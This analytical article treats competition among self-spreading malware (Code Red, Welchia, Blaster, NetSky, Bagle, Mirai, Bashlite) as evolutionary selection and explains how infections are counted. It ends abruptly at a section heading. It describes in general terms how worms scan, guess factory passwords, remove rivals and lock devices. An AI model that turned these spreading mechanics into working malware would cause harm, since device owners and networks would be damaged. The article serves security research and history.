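# Competition among self-spreading malware and botnets as observed selection in software replicators

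## How self-spreading programs compete, and how their numbers are counted

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. A botnet is a set of infected machines controlled by an operator, and many botnets spread like worms, with each infected machine searching for others to infect. Since about 2001, these programs have repeatedly ended up on the same machines. Some delete the other infections they find, some close the security hole they entered through so that other programs can't use it, and some do both.

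A self-spreading program is what evolutionary theory calls a replicator, which is anything that makes copies of itself that inherit its traits. A machine it can infect is a host, and versions that differ in at least one inherited trait are variants. Hosts are limited in number, so variants compete for them. Few contests between software replicators have been measured outside a laboratory, and some of the best records come from worms and botnets. Finding out whether the more aggressive variants won, and how quickly, requires counts of infected machines that are harder to get than news reports of botnet sizes suggest.

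### From scan to infection

Mirai, a botnet of cameras, video recorders and home routers that appeared in 2016, shows how such programs usually spread. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, describes the steps, based on the program's published source code. An infected device sends connection requests to random internet addresses. When another device answers, the bot tries ten username and password pairs from a built-in list of 62. If one works, the bot sends the address and password to a report server. A loader, the operator's server for installing malware on devices the bots have found to be open, then logs in, identifies the type of system and installs a matching copy. The new bot starts scanning too, and waits for instructions from the command server, the machine from which the operator sends orders. Mirai's bots were mostly ordered to flood a website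 or network with traffic until it failed. Other programs get in through a software flaw instead of a weak password, and some bots copy themselves to new devices without a loader.

A host has limited bandwidth and processing power, so two programs that both flood targets, or both mine cryptocurrency, have to split them. One program may also delete the other, which is worse for the deleted program's operator than sharing. So a host is usually worth more to an operator when no rival program is on it. The exception is an infection that only occasionally relays a little traffic, which loses almost nothing by sharing the host as long as the other program doesn't interfere with it.

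Mirai's code includes rival removal, which means it stops processes that belong to competing malware, including other versions of Mirai. It also uses locking, which means closing the way in after infection. Griffioen (2022) describes in *Cyber Threat Intelligence* how the program shuts down the device's remote login service and occupies the port, the numbered channel, on which that service had been listening. Neither measure survives a restart, because Mirai runs only in memory. Switching the device off and on removes the infection and restores the original login service with its original weak password. Mirai therefore has no persistence, the ability of an infection to survive a restart, but a botnet can last for years even if each of its infections lasts only an afternoon.

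### Whether this counts as selection

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces natural selection to three principles: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Any entities that meet these conditions can evolve. Malware programs vary in traits such as their password lists, the software flaws they exploit, how fast they scan, and which rivals they can recognise and delete. Inheritance is close to perfect because a new infection normally runs the same code as the infection that found its host. Variants spread at different rates when their differences affect how many new hosts an infection gains or how long it keeps its own.

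In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) observed that, as far as anyone knew, human engineers had written all new malware, except for a few working variants created when a virus's code was accidentally corrupted. They added that most automatic variation changed only the malware's appearance, to evade antivirus software, and concluded that without changes in function there could be no differences in reproductive success. That conclusion seems too strong, since a copy that a scanner misses outlives one that it catches. But they were right about human authorship, and this unusual source of variation affects how the record should be interpreted.

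Malware can undergo natural selection even though people write it. Lewontin's principles specify no mechanism of inheritance, and he said explicitly that cultural inheritance would do as well as genes. The principles also do not require variation to arise by chance. Human authorship does change the supply of new traits, because a programmer can study a rival's program and deliberately copy its best idea. Bacteria also pick up useful genes from one another, sometimes several at once, but they do not choose them for their effects. A shift in the numbers of existing variants is therefore selection in the ordinary sense, while the improvement of the programs from year to year is mostly design.

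Lewontin also pointed out that selection does not require scarcity, which accounts of botnet "wars" tend to leave out. Two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster, even though neither takes anything from the other.

### Three ways to gain a host

A variant can infect a machine that has no other malware, which is growth into unclaimed hosts, like that of bacteria in plentiful broth. It can also enter a machine that a rival still occupies and remove the rival, which is displacement. Or it can infect a machine that a restart has just cleaned. This is recapture, whether or not the same variant occupied the machine before.

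Reports often don't distinguish between growth, displacement and recapture. "Botnet B took over 40,000 devices" could describe any of the three, though each favors different traits. A botnet's growth is helped by a way into devices that no other program can enter. To displace another program, a botnet needs an opening that the occupant failed to lock and a way to remove the occupant. Recapture is a race to reinfect devices, in which fast scanning and a large existing botnet both help, and it doesn't require any program to delete another.

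How often devices are recaptured depends on how long infections last. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues) cites measurements in which most Mirai bots lasted a few hours. Such a botnet keeps its size only by constantly reinfecting devices. When an owner or a power cut restarts a device, the restart removes the malware, and another bot later finds the device and infects it again.

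Epidemiologists describe such a cycle with the reproduction number, R0, the average number of new infections caused by one infection when every other host is open. It equals the rate of new infections multiplied by the length of an infection. Suppose a bot would infect one new host every three hours if all were open, and lasts twelve hours before a restart. Then R0 is 4. In the simplest model, where there is only one variant and a cleaned host is open again immediately, the infection levels off when a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of hosts is infected, here three quarters. At that level, so many hosts are already infected that each bot causes, on average, one new infection before it disappears. The total stays flat even though the botnet replaces its entire membership about twice a day. If a second variant is scanning the same devices, this turnover means the balance between the two can shift substantially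 even if neither displaces the other from a device.

### Share and the selection coefficient

The natural measure of success in such a contest is share, the fraction of all infected hosts that one variant holds at a given time. Share alone is awkward for measuring speed, though, because a variant that holds 1% and a variant that holds 40% do not gain percentage points at the same pace even when their advantage is the same. Population geneticists avoid this by following the ratio of one type to the other. The selection coefficient, s, is the rate at which the logarithm of that ratio changes. For a variant whose share goes from p1 to p2 in a time t,

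s = [ln(p2/(1−p2)) − ln(p1/(1−p1))] / t

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a variant that rises from 10% to 50% of infected hosts in ten days. The ratio of its hosts to all others goes from 1:9 to 1:1, the logarithm goes from about −2.20 to 0, and s is 2.20/10, or about 0.22 a day. The ratio grows by roughly a quarter each day and doubles about every three days. At the same s, a variant that starts from 1% would reach only about 8% after ten days, and a variant that starts from 50% would reach 90%. When more than two variants are present, the formula compares one of them with all the rest pooled together.

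The selection coefficient, s, does not show whether a variant gained share by taking hosts from a rival or by spreading to other devices. For example, variant A might start with 90,000 hosts and variant B with 10,000. If each has 50,000 ten days later, A has lost 40,000 hosts, either because B displaced it or because A lost the race to recapture them. If A instead still has 90,000 and B has grown to 90,000 on devices that A could never enter, A has lost nothing. B's share and its s are the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires the absolute numbers and preferably the history of individual hosts.

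Estimating s from growth rates can also mislead. If two populations grow exponentially and do not affect each other, s is the difference between their growth rates, so each can be measured separately. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin, 2010) explains when this fails. If the two types interact, s can change with their relative numbers, and malware that removes its rivals interacts with them directly. Crowding can also change s. In one of Chevin's examples, two types grow at different rates but have the same maximum population, and s falls towards zero as the population approaches that maximum. A botnet that only scans faster would lose its advantage in the same way once the hosts were full, except that restarts keep clearing some of them. An s measured in the first days of an outbreak should therefore not be projected over the following months. Chevin also recommends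 multiplying s by the generation time before comparing species, and the same applies when comparing a worm that spreads in minutes with a botnet that spreads over weeks.

### Counting infections

No one has a register of infected machines. Researchers infer the numbers from the traffic that infections give off, mainly with four instruments.

A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses that records the scans reaching it. Because the addresses are unused, a device that contacts them is probably scanning at random. Antonakakis and colleagues used 4.7 million such addresses to follow Mirai, whose scan packets carried a recognisable mark. Smaller telescopes also work. With about 65,000 addresses, Griffioen received a packet from a typical infected device every seven minutes. A telescope gives good time series, but it misses malware that picks its targets from a list, and it can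 assign a scan to a variant only if something in the packets identifies the variant.

A honeypot is a decoy machine left open to attack to record attackers and collect their malware. Over four months, the Mirai researchers' honeypots logged 80,000 connection attempts and collected 151 different programs, 141 of them versions of Mirai. Analysts can extract passwords, the names of command servers and the list of rivals a program tries to remove from such samples, but the number of samples is a poor measure of the number of infected hosts.

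With a sinkhole, defenders take control of an internet name or address that bots contact for orders and count the machines that connect. This measures one operator's botnet directly, usually as the operator loses it. Antonakakis and colleagues used a related, less intrusive method to estimate the relative sizes of competing Mirai botnets. They took 67 command server names from their samples and looked at how often machines looked up those names, relying partly on the records of a large American internet provider.

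Researchers use crawlers to measure peer-to-peer botnets, in which bots pass orders to one another and there may be no central server to seize. A crawler poses as a bot, asks each bot it meets for the addresses of others, and then contacts those in turn. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, tracked two such botnets, Hajime and Mozi, for eight months, rechecking known bots about once a minute. Mozi's identifiers are an unreliable way to count devices. Each bot generates its identifier at startup from the device's clock and some internal numbers, and the researchers found many duplicates, probably because devices of the same model restart in nearly the same state. A bot also takes a new identifier after every restart, so one device can appear as several.

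### Changing and shared addresses

For most botnets the only identifier is the internet address, and addresses do not match machines one to one. Providers reassign addresses, often daily, so one infected camera appears under a series of them. This address churn inflates counts. Providers and home routers also place many devices behind a single address, which lowers counts.

The inflation grows with the length of the count. Böck and colleagues tested this on a known number of measurement devices in volunteers' homes. Counting every address seen gave 1.14 times the true number over one day, 2.06 times over a week and 5.12 times over 28 days. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) compares internet providers by daily averages, on the grounds that churn begins to distort counts after about 24 hours, but the 14% excess after one day suggests that the distortion begins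 slightly sooner. Counting only addresses active at the same moment worked almost perfectly on the volunteers' devices, which are nearly always on. But when Böck and colleagues left each device visible in only 30% of hours, to imitate bots that come and go, the better version of this method found only 42% of them over a day. Their own technique, which corrects for how long each provider's addresses usually last, still found 95%.

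Counting addresses underestimates the number of Mirai infections, mainly because many infected devices share an address. Griffioen could recognise an infection after its address changed, and followed 24 million infections over nine months of 2018. About 4 million moved to a new address, enough to inflate a count of addresses by about 20% overall and by 409% in one network that reassigned addresses every six hours. Sharing had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Counting addresses alone would have revealed only 55% of the infections, and one small network had 287 infections behind a single address. The modest effect of address changes is compatible with the fivefold inflation in the other test, because the volunteers' devices ran for weeks, whereas most Mirai infections ended before their address changed.

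A botnet's reported size should come with a date and a time window. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai scans from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, but they put the peak at about 600,000 devices by counting those scanning at the start of each hour. Some of that gap comes from devices changing addresses, and some from real turnover in the infected devices.

Counts can also be wrong because the test for infection is wrong. In March 2025, reports put a botnet named Eleven11bot at 86,400 devices. GreyNoise (2025), a company that monitors internet scanning, estimated that there were probably fewer than 5,000, because the supposed sign of infection was part of the normal remote management protocol of a common brand of chip. Shadowserver, which had used that sign in its *Compromised IoT Report*, suspended its reporting on the botnet. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the network company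 Nokia stood by its estimate of about 30,000, which it had derived from attack traffic and crawling. The estimates published that week differed by a factor of more than seventeen.

Many of these errors, though large, cancel when estimating s. If a method counts variant A at twice its true number and variant B at five times, the ratio of B to A is wrong by a factor of 2.5 on every date. Taking logarithms turns that factor into an added constant, and subtracting the earlier value from the later one removes it. The estimate of s is then correct if only those two variants are present, although their shares are still wrong. A bias that changes between the two dates does distort s, as when a variant spreads into a country whose providers reassign addresses every few hours, or when one count covers a day and the next a month.

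Evidence that one variant displaced another is weaker. If an address shows variant A on Monday and variant B on Tuesday, B may have taken over the host from A. Equally, the host may have lost A in an overnight restart and caught B afterwards, or the provider may have given the address to a different customer's camera.

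## The Windows worms Code Red, Welchia and NetSky, 2001 to 2004

In the summer of 2001, three worms spread within four weeks through one flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. Two were versions of Code Red, and the third was an unrelated program that contained the name "CodeRedII". Network telescopes were already running, so this is one of the earliest contests between worms with usable data.

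### Code Red and its corrected version

Code Red appeared on 12 or 13 July 2001. Each infected server ran about a hundred scanning routines at once, each attacking a series of supposedly random internet addresses. The first version mistakenly started its random number generator from the same values on every machine, so every infected server worked through the same hundred lists in the same order. A new infection mostly attacked machines that earlier infections had already tried. As Staniford, Paxson and Weaver explained in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002), the number of infected servers therefore grew linearly instead of exponentially.

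The mistake also made the worm easy to track. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, used a network telescope of about 16 million unused addresses, 23 of which came early in the lists. A newly infected server probed all 23 within fifteen minutes, which distinguished it from ordinary scans. Although the first version grew very poorly, the repetition helped it reinfect servers within a small set of addresses. Restarting a server removed the infection but left the flaw, and every new infection began at the top of the same lists, so a cleaned server was likely to catch the worm again.

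On the morning of 19 July someone released a second version. It was nearly identical to the first, but each infected machine now seeded its random number generator with a different value. Moore and colleagues counted 359,000 infected addresses in under fourteen hours, with about 2,000 new ones a minute at the peak. Eichman (2001), in *'Code Red' does not seem to be scanning for IIS*, described the change at the Chemical Abstracts Service in Ohio. Its network received probes from 8,247 addresses during all of 18 July, and from 115,124 in one hour the next day. The network seemed to appear early in the first version's lists, so its logs probably make that version look more common than it was.

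Staniford (2001), in *Code-Red*, used hourly figures from the same network to work out, on the night after the outbreak, that a second version must exist. Let *a* be the fraction of vulnerable servers that are infected, and K the number of others that each infected server finds per hour at the start. Once a fraction *a* is infected, only 1 − *a* of the servers it finds are new, so

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

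The solution is an S-shaped curve, exponential at first and flat once most servers are infected. It fitted the logs well with K at 1.8 an hour, a rate at which the number of infections at first doubles every 23 minutes. Identical lists could not have produced such a curve, and a worm growing that fast could not have been loose for days unnoticed, so it had to be new that morning. Disassembly later confirmed this. Moore and colleagues compared their telescope data with the same model, with K at 1.6 an hour.

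The hourly log also allows a rough estimate of the selection coefficient, s. Before the second version arrived, the network received a steady rate of about 13,400 scans an hour. If all of those scans came from the first version and its rate stayed constant, the ratio of second-version to first-version scans rose from about 0.26 to 7.7 in two hours, and s was about 1.7 an hour. This is close to K, as expected when one variant is hardly growing. By the afternoon, the second version accounted for roughly 97% of the scans.

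The second version of Code Red gained its share by infecting several hundred thousand servers that had no worm, rather than by displacing the first version. The first version had infected only a few thousand servers, and the second had no routine for removing it. This is almost the same as Lewontin's case of two bacterial strains in plentiful broth, with a programmer's correction as the only inherited difference.

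The same code spread more slowly two weeks later. Code Red was designed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and could start again on the 1st. A few machines with wrong clocks kept it going through late July, and on 1 August it spread again, with K at about 0.7. Since K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, Staniford and colleagues inferred that a little under 40% of the original pool remained and that owners had fixed more than half of the servers. Moore and colleagues checked this more directly by testing ten thousand of the originally infected addresses every day. Only about a third of the servers they could test had the patch when August began, and the figure reached 64% only after the second outbreak. Patching therefore explains only part of the drop. New filters and machines taken offline may account for some of the rest.

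### Code Red II and its end date

Code Red II appeared on 4 August. Permeh and Maiffret (2001) analysed it in *CodeRedII* and found an entirely new program that shared only its method of entry with Code Red. It ran 300 scanning routines at a time, or 600 on Chinese-language systems, and mostly targeted nearby addresses. An internet address of that period had four parts. Half of Code Red II's attacks went to addresses with the same first part as the infected machine's, three eighths to addresses that shared the first two parts, and one eighth to addresses anywhere on the internet. This made the search efficient, because neighbouring addresses often belong to one organisation that runs the same software throughout. It also let the worm spread quickly inside a company once it had passed the firewall.

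The published analyses of Code Red II's code describe a timed restart but no routine that looks for Code Red, although researchers often describe the worm as having killed Code Red. After spreading for a day, or two days on Chinese-language systems, Code Red II restarted the machine. Russell, Maiffret and Permeh (2001), in *CodeRed II ARIS Incident Analysis*, point out that this cleared any worm held only in memory, as Code Red was. By their account it also cleared Code Red II, leaving only a backdoor, a hidden way for anyone to control the server. Moore and colleagues instead report that the worm lay dormant for a day, restarted the machine, began to spread only then, and survived later restarts. The step-by-step disassembly is the more direct evidence, so the first account is probably right.

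If it is, Code Red II did not keep the servers it took from Code Red. The restart left them unpatched and open to whichever worm reached them first. Code Red II was well placed to do so because it ran three times as many scanning routines and, in many cases, had already infected nearby machines. The "killing" would then have been a combination of the restart removing Code Red and Code Red II reinfecting the servers faster.

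Moore and colleagues' telescope recorded connection attempts without their contents, so its data could not distinguish Code Red from Code Red II. It recorded no change in the overall probe rate when Code Red II began to spread, as expected if the new worm was using the same servers. The worms can be told apart in server logs because their requests contain different filler characters. Katz (2001) found about two Code Red II requests for each Code Red request in one operator's logs on the first day. Later that year the network security company Arbor Networks measured a ratio of three to one. These ratios cannot be used to calculate a selection coefficient, or even each worm's share of infected servers. Seven eighths of Code Red II's probes went to addresses close to the infected server's own, so logs from a network with many infected neighbours would overcount it and logs from an isolated network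 would undercount it. This error varies between networks, so it does not cancel when two are compared.

The best series of observations came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, whose monitors identified each attacker by the content of its request. Staniford and colleagues saw Code Red II take some time to overcome Code Red there, and they judged that working out the interplay fully would be "a significant undertaking". Over the following months the laboratory logged 139,000 addresses attacking with Code Red, 125,000 with Code Red II and 63,000 with Nimda, a worm released that September. About 20,000 addresses attacked with two of the worms and 1,000 with all three.

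Displacement might show up among those 20,000, but restarts, reassigned addresses or two worms running side by side would leave the same record. Reassignment was common. Moore and colleagues saw two million infected addresses in the first half of August, but never more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period.

A contributor to the mailing-list thread where Katz had posted copied in a warning from UNIRAS, a British government alert service. UNIRAS wrongly predicted that Code Red II would overwrite the earlier versions and that by 6 August no systems except Chinese ones should still have Code Red. Code Red outlasted Code Red II because Code Red II checked the machine's clock against a built-in limit and stopped spreading from 1 October 2001.

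Ecologists can test whether one species suppresses another by removing the first and watching the second. Code Red II's end date unintentionally created a similar test for Code Red. On 13 November 2001, *A Snapshot of Global Internet Worm Activity* (Song, 2001) reported that Code Red II was dead and that Code Red had become "the new Internet locust plague". *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms* (Paxson, 2005) describes the two worms as predator and prey, with Code Red coming back once its "predator" had gone.

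The timing fits, and suppression by Code Red II is the most likely explanation for at least part of the recovery. But Staniford and colleagues also observed that Code Red grew stronger with each monthly appearance, and they did not know why. They suggested that new servers might be joining the internet with the flaw still in place, since Windows 2000 Server installed IIS by default. Code Red's monthly cycle also makes the months hard to compare. Fulton (2001), in *Nimda Infections and code red resurgence*, observed from a university network in Auckland that restarts cleared many infections while the worm was dormant, and that attacks usually reappeared there around the 10th and then built up slowly. Nimda had also arrived on 18 September, two weeks before the end date, and spread partly through the backdoors that Code Red II had left open. The record includes measurements of Code Red's decline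 and return, but not of how much Code Red II contributed to either.

Nimda's use of those backdoors is the reverse of locking, because the earlier worm had made its hosts easier to enter. Code Red II returned after dying out. Paxson records that someone released it again with an end date of October 2003, and that another release followed in January 2004. Unlike an extinct biological lineage, a worm can return whenever someone with a saved copy changes the date and releases it.

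### Welchia against Blaster

The Blaster worm began to spread on 11 August 2003 through a flaw in a networking service that ran on most Windows computers, including ordinary desktops. Microsoft had published a patch on 16 July. During its first hours, Blaster doubled about every nine minutes. A network telescope monitoring 16 million unused internet addresses recorded a peak of nearly 15,000 scanning addresses in one hour and about 106,000 in a day.

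Welchia, which some companies called Nachi, followed on 18 August. Its author had built it to remove Blaster. It entered through the same flaw, or through a second one in IIS, then stopped Blaster's process and deleted its file. It then downloaded Microsoft's patch for several language versions of Windows, installed it and restarted the machine. Welchia kept running and searched for more machines, but it was programmed to delete itself once the year reached 2004. Later programs, including Wifatch and Hajime, closed the openings on home routers and other devices in a similar way.

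Of the programs described so far, only Welchia both removed a rival and locked the machine in a way that survived a restart. Its patch permanently prevented Blaster from infecting the machine, even after Welchia had deleted itself.

Welchia sometimes disrupted networks as much as the worm it removed. It sent a short test message, a ping, to each address before attacking it, and pings from thousands of machines clogged internal networks. Welchia badly disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet and also infected cash machines at two American banks. Even when the spreading causes no problems, installing a patch and restarting a computer without its owner's knowledge is risky.

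Most of Blaster's decline came before Welchia. The telescope's hourly count began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak, then halved roughly every twelve hours for about four days, until around 15 August, three days before Welchia appeared. During that time, owners were patching and disconnecting machines, and network operators were blocking the traffic. The count rose when Welchia arrived, because the new worm was searching for the same flaw.

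Paxson says that Welchia caused the bulk of the infections in the Blaster outbreak. It did not necessarily take those machines from Blaster, because by 18 August many more machines were vulnerable than were still infected with Blaster, and Welchia had a second way to infect machines that Blaster lacked. Welchia's code clearly shows that it removed Blaster wherever it found it, but nobody seems to have counted how often that happened.

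Blaster easily survived its rival, Welchia. In January 2004, Microsoft released a free removal tool, with which it reported cleaning 8 million computers, and Welchia's first version reached its end date. Both events should have lowered the telescope's count, but it changed very little. This suggests that most of the remaining scanning came from Blaster, on machines that neither Welchia nor the tool had reached.

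In August and September 2004, a year after the outbreak, the same telescope still recorded up to 500 scanning addresses an hour and 4,100 a day, 3% to 4% of the original peaks. By then Welchia's successors, released in February 2004 with end dates of their own, had also stopped. Blaster had kept infecting new machines as its old hosts disappeared, and most of the remaining infections dated from after the first week. Researchers grouped the addresses into blocks of 256, so that a machine whose provider gave it a new address nearby would not look like a new infection, and found that 73% of the blocks with infections in 2004 had shown none during the outbreak. A year later, eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* reported that Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies a day.

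The 8 million computers that Microsoft cleaned also show how small a share of infected computers a telescope may detect. Blaster picked a starting address and scanned upwards in blocks of twenty, rather than choosing each target at random, so many infected computers would never have scanned the telescope's block. A separate project that pooled firewall logs from tens of thousands of sites found 208,000 addresses scanning for the flaw, about twice the telescope's figure but far below Microsoft's. The percentages above are more reliable than the totals, provided that the telescope missed about the same fraction throughout the year.

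Welchia did not eliminate Blaster because it could patch only the machines it reached while active, and its first version was active for less than five months. Unpatched machines kept coming online, including new computers and old ones whose owners had reinstalled Windows from the original discs. A competing worm with no end date might have patched more of them, but it would have kept scanning the internet indefinitely.

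Paxson attributes the disappearance of 80% of the Code Red II infections then in circulation to the onset of Blaster, an unrelated worm. The likeliest reason is that alarm over Blaster led owners to patch and clean their machines, which removed other infections too. If so, a fall in one variant as another rises is not enough to show that the second took over the first one's machines.

### NetSky, Bagle and Mydoom

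The worms competing in early 2004 spread as email attachments, and in most cases infected a computer only when somebody opened the file. The winner had no network service to shut down afterwards, so locking in the usual sense was impossible, and someone who had opened one bad attachment might well open another.

Bagle appeared on 18 January and Mydoom on 26 January. Both let outsiders control infected computers, which was useful for sending spam. Mydoom, which posed as a notice about undelivered mail, was the fastest-spreading email worm seen until then. The email filtering company MessageLabs found it in one out of twelve messages at its peak. NetSky followed on 16 February. Its author, a German student named Sven Jaschan, later said he had originally wanted it to remove the other two.

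NetSky deleted the Windows settings that started Mydoom when the computer was switched on, and later versions did the same to Bagle. The rival could keep running until the next restart but would not start again afterwards. Bagle's authors responded by adding a routine that removed NetSky, and later used NetSky's own check for duplicate copies against it. NetSky left a mark in memory so that a second copy would detect the first and quit. Later Bagle versions created the same marks, so a newly arrived NetSky quit as if it were already installed. This came close to locking, but it kept out only one rival.

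The authors also wrote messages to one another in their code, where antivirus analysts would find and publish them. NetSky called Bagle's author a "looser". A Bagle version told NetSky's author not to ruin "our bussiness" and asked "wanna start a war?" One NetSky version complained that a new Mydoom's author had stolen its idea. News coverage of the "worm war" relied heavily on these messages. They are good evidence of what the authors intended, but not of how many computers one worm took from another. They also explain some of the authors' haste. Around the end of February, Bagle's authors released about eight versions in a week, and nearly thirty versions of NetSky appeared in under three months.

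NetSky was far more common than Mydoom or Bagle in reports to the antivirus company Sophos. Sophos attributed about 70% of the virus reports it received in the first half of 2004 to Jaschan, who had also written Sasser, a worm that spread through a Windows flaw without using email. Over the whole year, one version, NetSky-P, made up more than a fifth of Sophos's reports, while the most common Mydoom and Bagle versions each made up less than 3%.

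These figures count reports and infected messages, not infected computers, so a worm that sends ten times as many emails from each machine looks ten times as common. They also don't show what was on a computer before NetSky arrived. Claims of displacement in this case were based only on the removal routines and the insults, and no published count tracked individual machines from one worm to another.

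Removing rival worms is a poor explanation for NetSky's lead. The first Mydoom was programmed to stop spreading on 12 February, and the first Bagle on 28 January. NetSky appeared after both dates, so its earliest versions were removing infections that had already stopped spreading. Other worms were also removing Mydoom. Deadhat had been entering computers through Mydoom's backdoor and deleting it since early February, and a new version of Welchia released that month removed it too. Because Mydoom had an end date and three worms began removing it within weeks of each other, nobody can say how much of its decline NetSky caused.

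How the worms got onto computers explains more. NetSky-P, which appeared in late March, exploited an old flaw to run its attachment on unpatched computers as soon as the user viewed the message. Some of its emails also claimed that an antivirus program had found the attachment clean. Some versions of Bagle came in password-protected archives, with the password in the message. This hid the worm from many mail scanners, but the victim had to enter the password. Zafi-B, second on Sophos's list for 2004 with nearly a fifth of reports, is not known for removing rival worms. It wrote its messages in several languages and chose among them by the recipient's address. A worm could evidently become very common in 2004 without attacking its competitors, as long as people opened its emails.

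German police arrested Jaschan on 7 May 2004, after Microsoft had offered a reward for information. NetSky-P topped Sophos's list for the whole of that year and stayed near the top in 2005 with nobody maintaining it, so NetSky's lead did not depend on new versions. The arrest mattered more to Bagle's authors, because it removed their most active opponent. They kept releasing new versions for years and used the infected computers to send spam. Bagle never came near NetSky in the counts, but it was probably the more successful business, because NetSky had no evident way of making money.

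## Mirai in 2016 and 2017 and the release of its source code

The people behind Mirai, like those behind Bagle, wanted to make money from infected machines. Mirai began spreading in August 2016. Its source code became public at the end of September, and within months dozens of botnets were running versions of it and competing for the same devices.

### Bashlite and the market for attacks

Mirai's main rival was Bashlite, also called Gafgyt or Qbot, a family of programs in fairly wide use since about 2014. Like Mirai, Bashlite logged in to devices with factory-set passwords and used the devices to flood targets with traffic. KrebsOnSecurity (2017), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, traced much of the demand for such attacks to the online game Minecraft. A large Minecraft server could earn its owner more than $50,000 a month, and players soon moved elsewhere if it kept going down. Server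 owners therefore had reason to pay for attacks on competitors and for protection against attacks on their own servers.

Two of Mirai's authors, Paras Jha and Josiah White, ran a small company that sold such protection. White told Krebs that he had also written parts of Bashlite, including the part that spread it to new devices. The Justice Department announced in December 2017 that Jha, White and Dalton Norman had pleaded guilty to operating Mirai.

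Mirai improved on Bashlite in several ways. Bashlite tried six usernames and fourteen passwords. Mirai's list of 62 username and password pairs included most of these and added the factory logins for particular cameras and routers. Its scanner was also faster because it didn't keep track of each probe while waiting for an answer. Marzano, Alexander and colleagues add in *The Evolution of Bashlite and Mirai IoT Botnets* that every Mirai bot could search for new devices, while only some versions of Bashlite could.

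Mirai got into devices such as cameras with factory passwords. Other bots could use the same passwords, so Mirai removed rivals such as Bashlite and locked each device on arrival. The devices also had little capacity for bots to share. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that most Mirai bots scanned at less than 250 bytes a second, about 6,000 times slower than Slammer, a worm that infected Windows servers in 2003.

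Marzano and colleagues describe the earlier Bashlite as disabling remote logins too. If every version had done so in 2016, Mirai could not have logged in to a device that Bashlite occupied, and its removal routine would have had little to remove. Either many versions of Bashlite left remote logins enabled, or Mirai gained most of Bashlite's devices by reaching them first after a restart. In the second case, Mirai's faster scanner and longer password list explain more of its gains than its removal routine does.

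### The fight with Bashlite's operators

On 10 July 2016 Jha, using the name Anna-Senpai, announced on a hacking forum that his malware removed Bashlite from devices and kept it from coming back. Other members at first dismissed this as idle boasting, but KrebsOnSecurity found later posts in the same thread suggesting that the malware did what he claimed. Researchers at the security company Flashpoint saw a large shift around that time from Bashlite's usual infection pattern to a new one, and wrote that the new strain had crowded out all the others.

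That is the best evidence that Mirai displaced Bashlite, but it includes no numbers and is hard to reconcile with the other records. Antonakakis and colleagues' telescope first detected Mirai's scans on 1 August, three weeks after the announcement. They also collected 24 early Mirai programs from a public malware repository and date the aggressive removal of rivals to a sample from 29 September. The routine must be older than that sample, since Jha told one of his victims the day before that he had a "good killer so nobody else can assemble a large net". He may have been running an earlier program with a different scanner in July, or the repository may have received his versions late.

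Much of the fight took place away from the devices. In the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2017), Jha admitted to a feud with rival botnet operators in August 2016. He sent fraudulent complaints to the companies hosting their servers, conspired to flood those servers with traffic, and took part in a scheme to hijack internet addresses that belonged to others. The Justice Department's charging document, *Information* (2017), says he did this "to consolidate and maximize the power of the Mirai botnet".

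KrebsOnSecurity says the complaints were about real Bashlite command servers. Mirai attacked hosting companies that were slow to respond. One of them, Frantech, shut down the reported server only after Mirai had knocked the company offline.

Deleting Bashlite from a camera took one bot from its operator, but shutting down the command server could take the whole botnet. Shutting down the server also worked against Mirai. In late September, Mirai was attacking ProxyPipe, a company that protected Minecraft servers. ProxyPipe complained to the command server's hosting company and then to one network provider after another, until the fifth provider in the chain cut the server off. The attacks shrank to 80 gigabits per second, which ProxyPipe could handle. Mirai's attack on Krebs's site earlier that month had exceeded 600 gigabits per second.

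In September, Israeli police arrested the two operators of vDOS, a large attack-for-hire service that got much of its capacity from a Bashlite botnet. Any fall in Bashlite's numbers that autumn would therefore have had at least two causes, the arrests and competition from Mirai.

Bashlite survived all this. Marzano and colleagues ran 47 honeypots around Brazil from January to November 2017, and identified command servers at 486 addresses for Bashlite and 90 for Mirai. These counts don't show which had more bots, since a hundred small botnets need more servers than one large one. The Mirai count is also too low, because its bots looked up their servers by name and the researchers could find addresses for only about half the names. Later versions of Bashlite also adopted Mirai's tactic, and Trend Micro's *Worm War* reports that recent ones can remove rival malware.

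### Growth from August to November 2016

Antonakakis and colleagues followed Mirai from its first day to the end of February 2017. They used the telescope, honeypots and records of name lookups, as well as regular scans of the internet to identify the infected devices and a program that posed as a bot to record the operators' commands. They gathered 1,028 different Mirai samples.

The count depended on a quirk of Mirai's fast scanner, which set a normally random number in each probe equal to the address it was probing. Chance would have produced about 86 such packets over the whole study, and the telescope recorded 116 billion. This pattern identifies Mirai almost perfectly, but every botnet that kept the original scanner produced it, so the telescope could not distinguish one Mirai botnet from another.

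On 1 August 2016 a single server scanned the internet for about two hours, probably so that the operators could list open devices. Forty minutes later the Mirai botnet appeared, with 834 devices scanning in the first minute and 11,000 infected within ten minutes. Within 20 hours it had infected 64,500.

The study gives an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, but growth then slowed. Going from 11,000 infections to 64,500 took almost 20 hours, which is about two and a half doublings at nearly eight hours each. The botnet later grew several times larger, so it had not run out of devices to infect. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that growth slowed because the infected devices were too slow, password guesses often failed, or the loader could not keep up.

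In September the number of infected devices levelled off between 200,000 and 300,000. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of them. In late November the total briefly reached about 600,000, and by the end of February 2017 it had fallen to about 100,000.

### Thirty-three botnets from one program

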